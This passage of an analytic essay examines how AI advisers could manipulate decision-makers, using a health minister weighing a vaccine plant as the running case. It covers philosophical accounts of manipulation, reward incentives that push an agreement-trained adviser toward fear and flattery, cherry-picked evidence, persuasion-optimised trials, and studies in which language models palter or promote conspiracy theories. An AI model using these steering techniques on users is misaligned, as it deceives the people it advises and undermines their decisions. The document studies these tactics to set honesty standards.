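Noggle has to distinguish this from pressure that changes which option is best. If the minister would lose her job by refusing, approving the plant may be the better choice for her, and she makes no mistake by giving in. Manipulative pressure is too weak to change which option is best, and it works only because she reacts to it out of proportion. Open nagging fits this description well. By Friday the minister still thinks that the plant is a waste of 400 million, and she knows that stopping it is worth another week of tiresome messages,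 but she signs to make the messages stop.

Cohen objects that people often give in to manipulative pressure sensibly. In one case he discusses, a couple are arguing about whether to go camping. The partner who wants to go asks the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The other parent correctly judges that a camping trip is now better than disappointing them. That parent has made no mistake and shown no weakness of will, but most people would say the partner was manipulative.

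Noggle could answer that the partner changed the circumstances and did nothing to the other parent's mind. His original theory did not cover such cases. Cohen thinks this restriction conflicts with how people use the word, and that there is no sharp line between influencing a person and influencing her surroundings.

His other counterexample is harder to set aside in this way. A man is dithering between two options, and you can see that he will end up choosing the one that is best by his own lights. You worry that it will soon be unavailable, so you rush and prod him until he shouts that he'll take it. This pressure bypassed his reasoning, yet he chose what he himself thought best. Noggle might say that the man chose it for the wrong reason, to get rid of you. That reply has some force, but Noggle would then have to give up the claim that pressure works through weakness of will, since the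 man didn't act against his own judgment.

The doctor's patient raises a similar problem. If he thinks a good relationship with his doctor matters more than his doubts about the drug, taking it is reasonable. Noggle would then have to say that the standard example of manipulative pressure isn't manipulation, or find some other mistake that the patient makes. Noggle and Cohen have continued the dispute in the Journal of Practical Ethics, with commentaries on each other's accounts.

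Cohen's own conclusion is that no definition will work. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning one with a set of typical features, none of which every case must have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he thinks the word rests on a metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The more of the following features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the better the metaphor fits:

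- the influencer intends to work the target like a mechanism
- he gets into her head
- he exploits her psychological vulnerabilities
- his methods are not transparent
- the effects are ones she doesn't want
- his behaviour departs from what people would expect in the situation

This explains why a simple lie may not seem manipulative. In another of Cohen's examples, a grumpy man who wants to avoid a conversation falsely tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market. The stranger ends up with a false belief, but the man has no plan for him and hasn't thought about how the stranger's mind works. The list also explains why the anchoring trick seems worse than an adviser's cheerful tone, without requiring a sharp line between them.

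The cluster view gives little guidance on borderline cases. Cohen accepts that we need some practical feel for manipulation before we can apply any criteria to it. People have that feel in marriages and shops, but they have had much less practice with AI advisers, and the last item on the list depends on expectations that are still forming. A developer who has to write a rule will need something more definite. Barnhill usefully suggests that we stop asking whether an influence is really manipulation, and instead pick out the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

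### Can a machine manipulate without meaning to?

People can manipulate without a clear plan, though most of these accounts describe someone who has one. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets her to do it. The manipulator need not realise this is his aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend to. Small children also manipulate their parents long before they can form the elaborate intentions that some theories require.

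The same question arises for software that tests different messages and keeps those that get people to buy, vote or stay online. Some of those messages would plainly be manipulative if a person had chosen them. The Stanford entry sets out several possible answers.

One view is that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind. This makes it easy to say that machines manipulate, but on its own it is too broad, because it would also count a thunderstorm that frightened a minister into approving a flood barrier. The opposite view is that manipulation requires intention, so a machine without any cannot manipulate. But suppose two ministers receive the same frightening message, chosen because it works on people like them, one from a human and the other from such a machine. On this view, only the first minister could complain of manipulation.

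A compromise is to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". This may be accurate, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do about that influence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on chatbots, instead argues that a system can have an intention to manipulate based on its designer's intention, though it concedes that this becomes more complicated when the system acts autonomously. On a looser version of this view, designers are to blame if they took too little care to prevent manipulation, even if they never intended it.

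In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) approaches manipulation from the victim's side. He imagines *Othello* rewritten so that Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's beliefs would still be flawed in the same way, so Klenk concludes that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. In his view, someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". The definition depends heavily on that qualification, since a woman who takes the bus because a thief stole her car is also acting as she does because of an injustice, but nobody has manipulated her.

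### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's account of the manipulator is more useful for judging an adviser. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he argues that manipulators are negligent because they choose a method that works without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it helps her recognise them and so makes her more likely to do what they support. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures and displays of emotion. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Iago plans with great care, but he is negligent in Klenk's sense because he doesn't care whether Othello sees any real reason for acting as Othello does.

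Klenk states the idea as two conditions, and someone who fails either is manipulating:

- if the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one
- the method he chooses would in fact reveal reasons to her

Neither condition requires a wish to mislead or harm anyone, so the account covers both trickery and pressure. It also does not require the influencer to care about the other person's interests. For example, someone who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new drug need not care what happens to every passer-by who reads it.

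The first condition concerns what would have happened in different circumstances, so it suits machines. Testers can give an adviser a case in which the frightening photograph is irrelevant and see whether it still uses the photograph, though they can't look up whether it cares about the minister's reasons. The condition resembles part of Gorin's definition, quoted by Cohen, which counts using methods that don't reliably track reasons as manipulation. But Gorin also counts someone who gives good reasons as a manipulator if those reasons don't motivate him. Klenk looks only at the choice of method, so a company could promote its drug purely for profit without manipulating anyone, provided it would use only methods that reveal reasons.

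The second condition is more troublesome because, taken literally, it counts the sincere but mistaken adviser as a manipulator, since a false 40% forecast reveals no reason to build anything. Elsewhere Klenk writes of an *attempt* to pick a method that reveals reasons, and on that reading the adviser would not count as a manipulator. That reading seems better, since the account is supposed to be about negligence.

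Klenk's account is also very broad. Cohen objects to Gorin's similar theory because an encouraging pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't reliably track reasons, yet isn't manipulation. Klenk can reply that some pats do help a person respond to her reasons, and he accepts that lovers and parents often manipulate innocently. His position is consistent, but because it counts some innocent influences as manipulation, we can't use his test alone to decide which influences to forbid.

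### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for terms that engineers could measure. They describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary, without settling on one definition.

*Incentives.* A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues identify such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows represent causal effects. The system has an incentive to control a feature of the world if a path of arrows runs from its decisions through that feature to its reward. For an adviser, the path might run from the briefing through the minister's belief to the reward. A system with such an incentive may still not act on it, because its training may be too short or the system too weak.

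A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this is not a claim about minds or moral status, and that it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts to preserve its influence over a person. If it does, that influence looks like the result of planning. Without a requirement of intent, a system that stumbled once on a harmful trick while trying things at random would count as a manipulator.

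*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. On one proposal, *harm* means that she would have been better off on balance if the system hadn't acted.

All four are hard to define or measure. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, and judgments of harm become political on subjects like public spending. On covertness, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. That scheme has no place for nagging, which she knows about and could resist. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use the same framework but cite guilt trips as a reason to treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation rather than a requirement.

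### An adviser trained only on agreement

Suppose a company trains an adviser with a single reward: one point whenever the user ends up agreeing with its recommendation, and nothing otherwise. Nobody tells it to frighten or flatter anyone. In training it recommends projects to many different officials, and half of the projects are worth building. It can give a full briefing, which wins agreement for 60% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. Or it can give a frightening briefing, which wins agreement 70% of the time whatever the project is like. (The figures are invented.)

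The full briefing scores an average of 0.4 points and the frightening one 0.7, so training pushes the adviser toward frightening briefings. This would happen even if every project were good, because the full briefing would then average only 0.6. If the adviser can choose what to recommend, it may learn to recommend whatever the official already favours, which is even easier. The health minister is inclined to refuse the plant, so it would tell her that refusing is wise, which wouldn't change her mind but might stop her from reconsidering.

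Carroll and colleagues make the same argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models to produce answers people approve of. They write that, without other constraints, such systems probably have an incentive to win approval by any means available. One possible example they give is that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because raters found that tone convincing. Developers normally train on more than agreement, so the imaginary adviser is an extreme case of a real tendency.

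If the trickery account judges fears by the manipulator's own standard, it has trouble with this adviser, which may have no view about which fears are excessive. Klenk's account avoids this trouble because training selected the frightening briefing for working, and would have selected it even if it had revealed no reasons. His account applies even when the adviser gives a former epidemiologist an excellent, complete briefing, if it does so only because nothing else gets her to agree.

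Of the dimensions that Carroll and colleagues describe, incentive is clearly present, since the adviser is rewarded only if the user agrees. The influence is also partly covert, because the minister can read every word but probably doesn't know how the company trained the adviser. Whether the influence is harmful depends on the project. If the plant is worth building, the public may be better off because she was frightened into building it.

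Intent is harder to judge than trickery or pressure. If an AI adviser switches to flattery when fear stops working on a decision-maker, it appears to be planning. If it keeps sending her frightening briefings, it may only be repeating what training rewarded before she ever met it, but that seems unlikely to make her situation any better. This is a good reason to examine how a system acquired its methods as well as what it plans during a conversation, and to hold the company that trained it responsible for a reward whose effects it could have foreseen.

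Rewarding the adviser for good outcomes may not stop it from frightening people. Suppose it gains a point when someone agrees to a good project and loses a point when someone agrees to a bad one. If half the projects are good, the full briefing scores 0.2 on average and the frightening one scores zero. If the adviser gets better at choosing projects, so that 90% of those it recommends are good, the full briefing scores 0.52 and the frightening one 0.56. With these figures, the frightening briefing scores higher once more than five in six of the recommended projects are good. An adviser that is nearly always right therefore has an incentive to frighten people, unless its training also rewards the way it wins their agreement.

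## Choosing the evidence and staging demonstrations

An adviser can steer the minister without frightening her, pestering her or telling her anything false, by choosing which true things she hears. We can use simple arithmetic to work out how far it could move her by showing her only studies that favour the vaccine plant.

### Three studies out of twelve

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 30% chance that the plant is worth building, and would approve it at 50% or more. There are twelve independent and equally reliable studies, six favouring the plant and six against it. Each favourable study doubles the odds that the plant is worth building, and each unfavourable one halves them.

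The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 30% means odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. If the minister reads all twelve studies, she doubles the odds six times and halves them six times. Her belief is therefore still 30%, and she refuses.

Now suppose the adviser shows her three of the favourable studies, and she assumes there are no others. She doubles the odds three times, from 0.43 to about 3.4. Odds of 3.4 to 1 are a probability of 3.4/4.4, or about 77%, so she approves the plant.

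The minister reasoned correctly from the three studies she read, but she was mistaken about how they were selected. Studies that shift the odds this much come out favourable two-thirds of the time if the plant is worth building, and one-third of the time if it isn't. If she knew that the adviser had picked the three most favourable of twelve studies, she would have learned only that at least three of the twelve were favourable. That is almost certain if the plant is worth building, but it is also 82% likely if it isn't, so her belief that the plant is worth building should rise only to about 34%. If the adviser had picked from six studies instead, her belief should rise to about 55%, and she should approve.

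On the trickery account, this selection is manipulation if the adviser expects the minister to mistake three studies for the whole literature, because it gives her a false belief without saying anything false. It isn't manipulation if she asked for the best case for the plant. Barristers select evidence without deceiving the court, which knows their role and will hear from the other side, but the minister has no opposing adviser unless somebody appoints one.

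### What a wary minister would infer

Two economists argued in 1981 that withholding evidence should backfire. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know he has counted the apples. He may keep quiet about the number, but he can't lie, because anyone can open the box later. If he says a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude it contains exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the exact number.

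Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

The minister could reason in the same way. Suppose she knows that there are twelve studies and that the adviser could have shown her as many as it liked. If it shows her only three favourable ones, she assumes that the other nine are unfavourable. Three doublings and nine halvings divide the odds by 64, so her belief falls below 1%. The adviser would do better to show her all six favourable studies. She would then assume that the other six are unfavourable and return to 30%, the same as if she had seen all twelve, so the adviser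 gains nothing by selecting studies for her.

This reasoning is sound, but it requires her to know what the adviser could have shown. Grossman's buyers know how many apples the box might hold and that the seller has counted them. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know". A minister can't easily check that. If she doesn't know whether her adviser found three studies or three hundred, its silence may mean that it is hiding something or has nothing more to tell.

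The minister's time is also limited. Grossman sets aside information that is hard to convey, such as a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to understand. Milgrom, however, considers a buyer who can take in only a few observations. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those she saw. She can't treat his silence about the rest as damning, because he had no opportunity to say more. A minister with time for only three of twelve studies is in a similar position. She can discount what she reads, but she doesn't learn what the other nine found.

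People also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple disclosure game in the laboratory. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. A minister deciding on a vaccine plant gets very little of the feedback that might make her warier. She may make such a decision once in her career, and if she refuses and no epidemic comes, she may never learn whether she was right.

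Suspicion can also mislead her when the adviser is honest. If it drew three of the twelve studies at random to save her time, and all three happened to favour the plant, a belief of 77% would be correct. A minister who suspected the adviser and lowered her belief to 34% would refuse when she should approve. Reading the studies more closely wouldn't help, because she would have the same three in either case, so she needs to know how the adviser picked them.

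### A test designed to be passed

An adviser that hides nothing can still steer a minister who reasons perfectly, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows the prosecutor's aim and how he designed the investigation.

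As in the earlier example, the minister starts out 30% confident that the plant is worth building and will approve it if her confidence reaches 50%. Nobody yet knows whether it is, but the adviser can commission one trial of the design. The adviser aims to get her approval whether or not the plant is worth building. She will know exactly how the trial works and will see the result.

The adviser's best trial is one that every good plant passes and that 3/7 of bad plants also pass. In 100 cases like this one, 30 plants would be good and 70 bad, and the results would be as follows:

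| | Good plants | Bad plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The minister knows that 30 of the 60 plants that pass are good, so when a plant passes, her belief that it is good rises to exactly 50%, which is just enough for her to approve it. When a plant fails, she knows it is bad and refuses. She therefore approves 60 plants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are good.

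She is right about 70 of the 100 plants with or without the trial. Without it, she would refuse every plant and be right about the 70 bad ones. With it, she correctly approves the 30 good plants and refuses 40 of the bad ones. Her mistakes change from turning down 30 good plants to building 30 bad ones at 400 million each. A trial that only good plants could pass would have made her right every time, but she would have approved only 30 plants instead of 60.

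The adviser can't raise the figure above 60%. If a share x of the bad plants pass, her belief after a pass is 30/(30 + 70x), which is at least 50% only if x is at most 3/7. If the adviser made the trial any easier, a pass would no longer convince her, so she would never approve.

The trial persuades the minister partly because bad plants can fail it. A failure proves that a plant is bad, and because the trial weeds out 40 bad plants, a pass is some evidence that a plant is good. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who openly tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which gives him credibility with the rest. An adviser's willingness to deliver bad news is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it seems.

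It is hard to say whether this is manipulation. The adviser has hidden nothing and put no pressure on the minister, and her belief of 50% is exactly what the evidence supports. It doesn't seem to be manipulation on the accounts based on hidden influence, trickery or pressure. It might be on Klenk's account, because the adviser chose the trial for its success rate in persuading her and would have chosen a less informative one if that had worked better. The minister can still fairly complain that her adviser could have found out the truth for her but instead designed a trial that left her no better off. This complaint seems to be more about loyalty than honesty. It would be weak against a vaccine company's salesman, but it is serious against an adviser whose job is to help her decide.

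The example depends on some special conditions, one of which is that the adviser doesn't know whether the plant is good when it designs the trial. If it already knew the plant was good, it would choose a trial that proved this beyond doubt, so choosing an easier one would be a warning, by the same logic as Grossman's apples.

The adviser also benefits from the decision being a plain yes or no. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a politician who can choose any policy along a scale, and a lobbyist whose preferred policy depends partly on the truth and partly on his employer's interests. The lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything if the truth matters more to him than those interests, and to fund no study if it matters less. They conclude that if biased studies do benefit an industry, the likely reasons are that their audience isn't fully rational, that lobbyists can distort the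 results, or that the payoffs differ from those in the model.

Knowing how the adviser works gives the minister some protection. Suppose she is credulous and the adviser can choose from twelve studies. Two favourable ones raise her confidence from 30% to 63%, and the adviser will nearly always find two. Over many such decisions, she would approve 96% of the time and be right only about 34% of the time. The minister who understands the trial approves 60% of the time and is right 70% of the time.

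### Live tests and simulations

In a demonstration, the target sees the result for herself. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention public taste tests, test drives and trial versions of software. These leave the seller little room to misreport the outcome, but he still decides how long the test drive lasts and which features the free version includes. Similarly, a minister who watches a demonstration still relies on the adviser to choose what she sees, even if she may no longer have to trust its report.

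Suppose the adviser arranges for the decision-maker to watch a small pilot line fill vials with vaccine. She can ask to see it again, but how much a second run tells her depends on why bad plants sometimes pass. If they pass by luck, with a chance of 3/7 on each run, a second pass raises her belief that the plant is good from 50% to 70%. If she approves only after two passes, she will be right in about 87 cases out of 100, compared with 70 if she approves after one.

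But the bad plants that pass may all be ones whose lines fill vials quickly but can't switch to a vaccine for a new virus. These would pass every time, so she would still be at 50% after a hundred runs. To detect them, she has to change the test, for example by having her own engineers name a different vaccine and watching whether the line can switch to it. A live test that she can alter as well as repeat is about the best evidence an adviser can offer, because she has to take almost nothing on the adviser's word.

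A simulation of an epidemic is different because its results depend on assumptions that someone put in. Suppose the plant would deliver vaccine eight weeks sooner. Infections that double every week multiply by 256 in that time, as long as there are plenty of people left to infect, while infections that double every four weeks multiply by 4. Either rate might be defensible for a disease that nobody has seen yet. The minister watches the infection spread across a map, once with the plant and once without, and the difference looks enormous or modest depending on the doubling time, which the map doesn't show. She would see much the same thing if she ran the same simulation again.

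Simulations also make it easy to select evidence. Researchers may take years to produce twelve studies, but an adviser could run a simulation a thousand times overnight with slightly different assumptions and show the minister the most alarming result. She would not know how many runs it had left out.

A simulation can still be rational persuasion if the minister can change the assumptions and see how the result changes. Her officials should be able to inspect the model and run it without the adviser. The adviser should also tell her which assumption matters most, since she won't have time to try them all. In this case the result depends so heavily on how fast infections double that an honest adviser would spend most of the demonstration on that number.

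### Conversations full of facts

The best evidence suggests that AI systems persuade people in conversation mainly with facts, or with claims that look like facts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. The most advanced of these models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, were among the leading ones in May 2025 but are now well behind the best.

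Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political opinion, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

They randomly gave the models different instructions about how to persuade. The plain instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were, for example, to tell stories or to recast the issue in terms of the participant's moral values. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. The moral approach did worse than the plain instruction.

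Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each additional claim, and density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the conditions they tested. They suggest that AI could therefore out-persuade even elite human persuaders, because it can produce information much faster.

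This is encouraging for anyone who feared that AI would persuade people mostly by psychological tricks, but the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of all the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

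The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a model to make up information. It made inaccurate claims slightly more often but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also added no persuasive power once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model trying to produce a lot of facts runs out of accurate ones. The evidence about density itself is somewhat weaker, because the researchers randomised the instructions and the training, not the number of claims. A model told to use facts may also have argued better in other ways.

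Even the accurate claims were one-sided, because each model had been given a position to argue for. Participants were in the position of the minister with her three studies, except that their evidence came one claim after another in conversation, and some of it was wrong. She could check one surprising figure during a nine-minute talk, but not 25. Rational persuasion, as defined, requires that she be able to weigh and reject the reasons she hears, which is hard when there are so many claims, even if most of them are true.

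### True claims for false conclusions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They recruited 3,996 Americans across four studies and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-checker judged 91% of the theories false. Participants then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

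Arguing for the true position gave the model little advantage on average. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it. A version without safeguards had similar effects. In that group, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it, and they rated it about equally unbiased in both cases. Arguing against the theory did produce more large changes, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the model argued for it.

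In the third study, the researchers told the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". When it argued for the theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from about 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against the theory, it was about as persuasive as before.

This instruction worked well, partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect while saying mostly true things. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side so that together they implied something false.

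Paltering was common without the instruction too. In the study of the standard model, the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average for all conversations that did so. A fact-checker reading these accurate conversations line by line would have found few errors, yet people came away more convinced of something that was probably false.

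The fourth study tested four of the most advanced models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when they argued for it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that won't argue for a conclusion it has good reason to think false, though the other three models did.

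In the first two studies, the researchers also had the model rebut its earlier false claims in a second conversation, which lowered belief to below its starting level. This is reassuring, but the correction came immediately, from a source that knew exactly what to correct. A minister whose adviser had paltered might not learn that anything needed correcting. Even if she did, there would be few false statements to rebut, and someone would have to supply everything the adviser had left out.

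These participants had picked subjects on which they were undecided. A minister may be harder to persuade on a policy she has already studied, but on a question that is new to her, such as a proposed vaccine plant, she is about as uncertain as they were.

### What an honest briefing has to include

An adviser can't show the minister everything, so a rule against leaving things out would be useless. A better standard is that a short briefing should leave her with roughly the same belief as the full evidence would. If six of the twelve studies favoured the plant and six didn't, showing her one of each would meet this standard, because she would stay at 30%. But equal space would be unfair if eleven of the twelve favoured the plant, because one of each would still leave her at 30%, when the full set would justify a belief of more than 99%.

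She also needs to know how the adviser selected the evidence. One sentence might be enough: "I found twelve studies, six on each side, and these are the strongest from each." Without this information, she can't tell whether three favourable studies should bring her estimate to 77%, 34% or almost zero. For demonstrations, the adviser should also report how many simulations it ran and whether it could have run a more revealing test with similar resources.

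The adviser should also give its own overall estimate, based on everything it knows. This is probably the best protection against paltering. An adviser can imply that the plant is a good investment without saying anything false, but if it thinks the chance of that is 30% and the minister asks, it must either tell her or lie. If it tells her, she will wonder why the three studies on her desk are so positive. If it lies, it has broken a much clearer rule, and her officials may be able to catch it by comparing the estimate with the ones it uses elsewhere. However, she may simply adopt the estimate and stop thinking about the evidence, so the adviser should also give the main reasons for and against.

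If a briefing contains 25 facts, it should identify the three or four the decision depends on, and someone other than the adviser should have enough time to check them. It may also help if the minister has to write a public statement of her reasons before she signs. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked people to draft a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Conversations against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while conversations promoting it raised that share by less than 9 points, whichever model was used. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. The posts were hypothetical, so this is only limited evidence that a public statement would help, but a minister has a good deal more to lose than the participants did by defending a weak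 case in public.

These demands may be reasonable for AI advisers even though nobody makes them of human officials, who pick out highlights for ministers every day. With a human official, a minister can usually ask someone else who has read the same papers, and she has a fair idea of how many papers one official can read. She may have neither advantage with an AI adviser. An adviser with a good case also loses little by being open. If nine of the twelve studies favoured the plant, a minister who saw all of them would reach about 96% confidence, well above the 77% she could reach from three hand-picked studies even if she didn't suspect they were hand-picked.

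## Emotional appeals and framing

An adviser that has chosen its evidence fairly still has to decide how to present it. It can give the health minister a table of expected deaths or show her photographs of an outbreak, and it can describe the same forecast as lives saved or as lives lost. These choices may affect her decision as much as the evidence does, even if everything she sees and hears is true.

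### Why a ban on emotional appeals would be too strict

The simplest rule would forbid the adviser to appeal to emotion at all. Officials could enforce it fairly easily, since spotting a frightening picture takes less judgment than working out how frightened the minister should be.

Fear of a real danger can be part of understanding it correctly. A driver who feels no alarm on learning at high speed that his brakes have failed probably hasn't understood his situation. If a minister treats a forecast of 12,000 deaths as just another number, a photograph of a crowded ward may improve her thinking, as a picture of a disease caused by smoking may for a smoker who knows only the statistics.

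According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation if what they plan to do is seriously immoral, since guilt can then be appropriate.

A ban on emotional appeals would also miss briefings that mislead by being too calm. An adviser that wanted the minister to refuse the plant could call 12,000 deaths "elevated seasonal mortality" and mention them between two paragraphs on procurement. She might then feel much less alarm than the facts warrant, though nobody could point to an emotional appeal in the briefing.

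### What makes an emotion fitting

A better rule would allow appeals to fitting emotions. Noggle's ideal for an emotion is that it should suit the situation, which we can break down into having the right object, having the right strength and being relevant to the choice. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly asks that appeals to emotion be accurate and relevant.)

Fear can be mistaken about its object, as when a walker is frightened of a garden hose because he takes it for a snake. It can also be a response to something real but too strong, as when someone with no allergy cancels a holiday for fear of wasps. Even a justified emotion can be irrelevant to a particular decision. The minister may be rightly furious with a construction company that lied to her last year. Her anger is a good reason to think twice before hiring it, but has no bearing on whether the country needs a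 vaccine plant.

The strength of an emotion is the hardest of these to judge, because fear has no unit of measurement. One rough method is to compare the danger with others the decision-maker already understands. If an epidemic would kill about as many people as a bad influenza winter she handled in office, it would be odd for her to fear it ten times as much. Her fear should also depend on how likely the epidemic is. A 5% chance of an epidemic deserves her attention, but less fear than one that has already begun. Reasonable people will still disagree about many cases, so this standard is most useful for identifying clear exaggeration or complacency.

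### Testing the outbreak photographs

Imagine that of every 1,000 people who catch the disease, 900 spend a week in bed, 95 need hospital treatment and 5 die. An epidemic that infected 2.4 million people would then kill 12,000.

The adviser might show the minister typical photographs, mostly of people ill at home, with some of busy wards and one of a funeral. Her fear would then be about the right thing, be relevant to her choice, and roughly match how bad an outbreak would be. But photographs can't show how likely the next outbreak is, and a minister looking at a full ward may easily start to think an epidemic is certain. The adviser should therefore put the probability beside the pictures.

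It might instead show her a child disfigured by a complication that affects one patient in 50,000. The photograph and the danger are real, but only about 48 people in the whole epidemic would have this complication. If the minister takes the child for a typical patient, her fear will be too strong. This resembles showing her three favourable studies out of twelve, but here a caption may not fully correct the impression, because she can read that the complication is rare and still keep picturing the child's face. A useful check is whether she would feel much the same after seeing photographs drawn at random from the outbreak.

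If the minister had dismissed the disease as a bad cold, one could defend the picture of the child because the shock might bring her fear closer to the right level. But a photograph of an ordinary hospital patient would probably correct her mistake without creating another.

The most difficult case arises when the photographs are typical but the adviser uses them to stop her thinking about cost. Whenever she asks what else 400 million could buy, it brings up the photographs of the wards. Her fear has the right object and strength, and it is relevant to whether she should build the plant, but it does not answer her question. She falls short of Noggle's ideal for attention because she is dwelling on one consideration at the expense of another that matters at least as much at that moment. An appeal to a fitting emotion can therefore be manipulation if its purpose is to crowd out another important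 consideration.

In this case, the timing of the pictures reveals the adviser's manipulation. Her officials could also check whether the adviser answered the question about cost. If the money would otherwise pay for cancer scans, the patients waiting for those scans could be pictured too, and concern for them would be as fitting as fear of the epidemic. An adviser that illustrates only one side can distort the choice even if every emotion it arouses is reasonable.

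### The same deaths in different words

Framing means choosing among equivalent descriptions of the same facts. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment on it. Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first programme, whose result was certain.

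Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 out of 600 people is the same result as letting 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

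They explain it by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost makes less difference to them than the one before. For illustration, let the felt value of a number of lives be its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8, so the certain option looks better. When the same people think about deaths, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of about 16, so the gamble looks better. (Their full theory also says that people weigh probabilities unevenly.)

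An adviser could use this result if the minister had to choose between two designs for the plant. Suppose a conventional design would certainly save 200 of the first 600 victims, while an experimental one had a one-in-three chance of saving them all and would otherwise save none. An adviser that preferred the experimental design could make the minister more likely to choose it by describing the outcomes in terms of deaths rather than lives saved.

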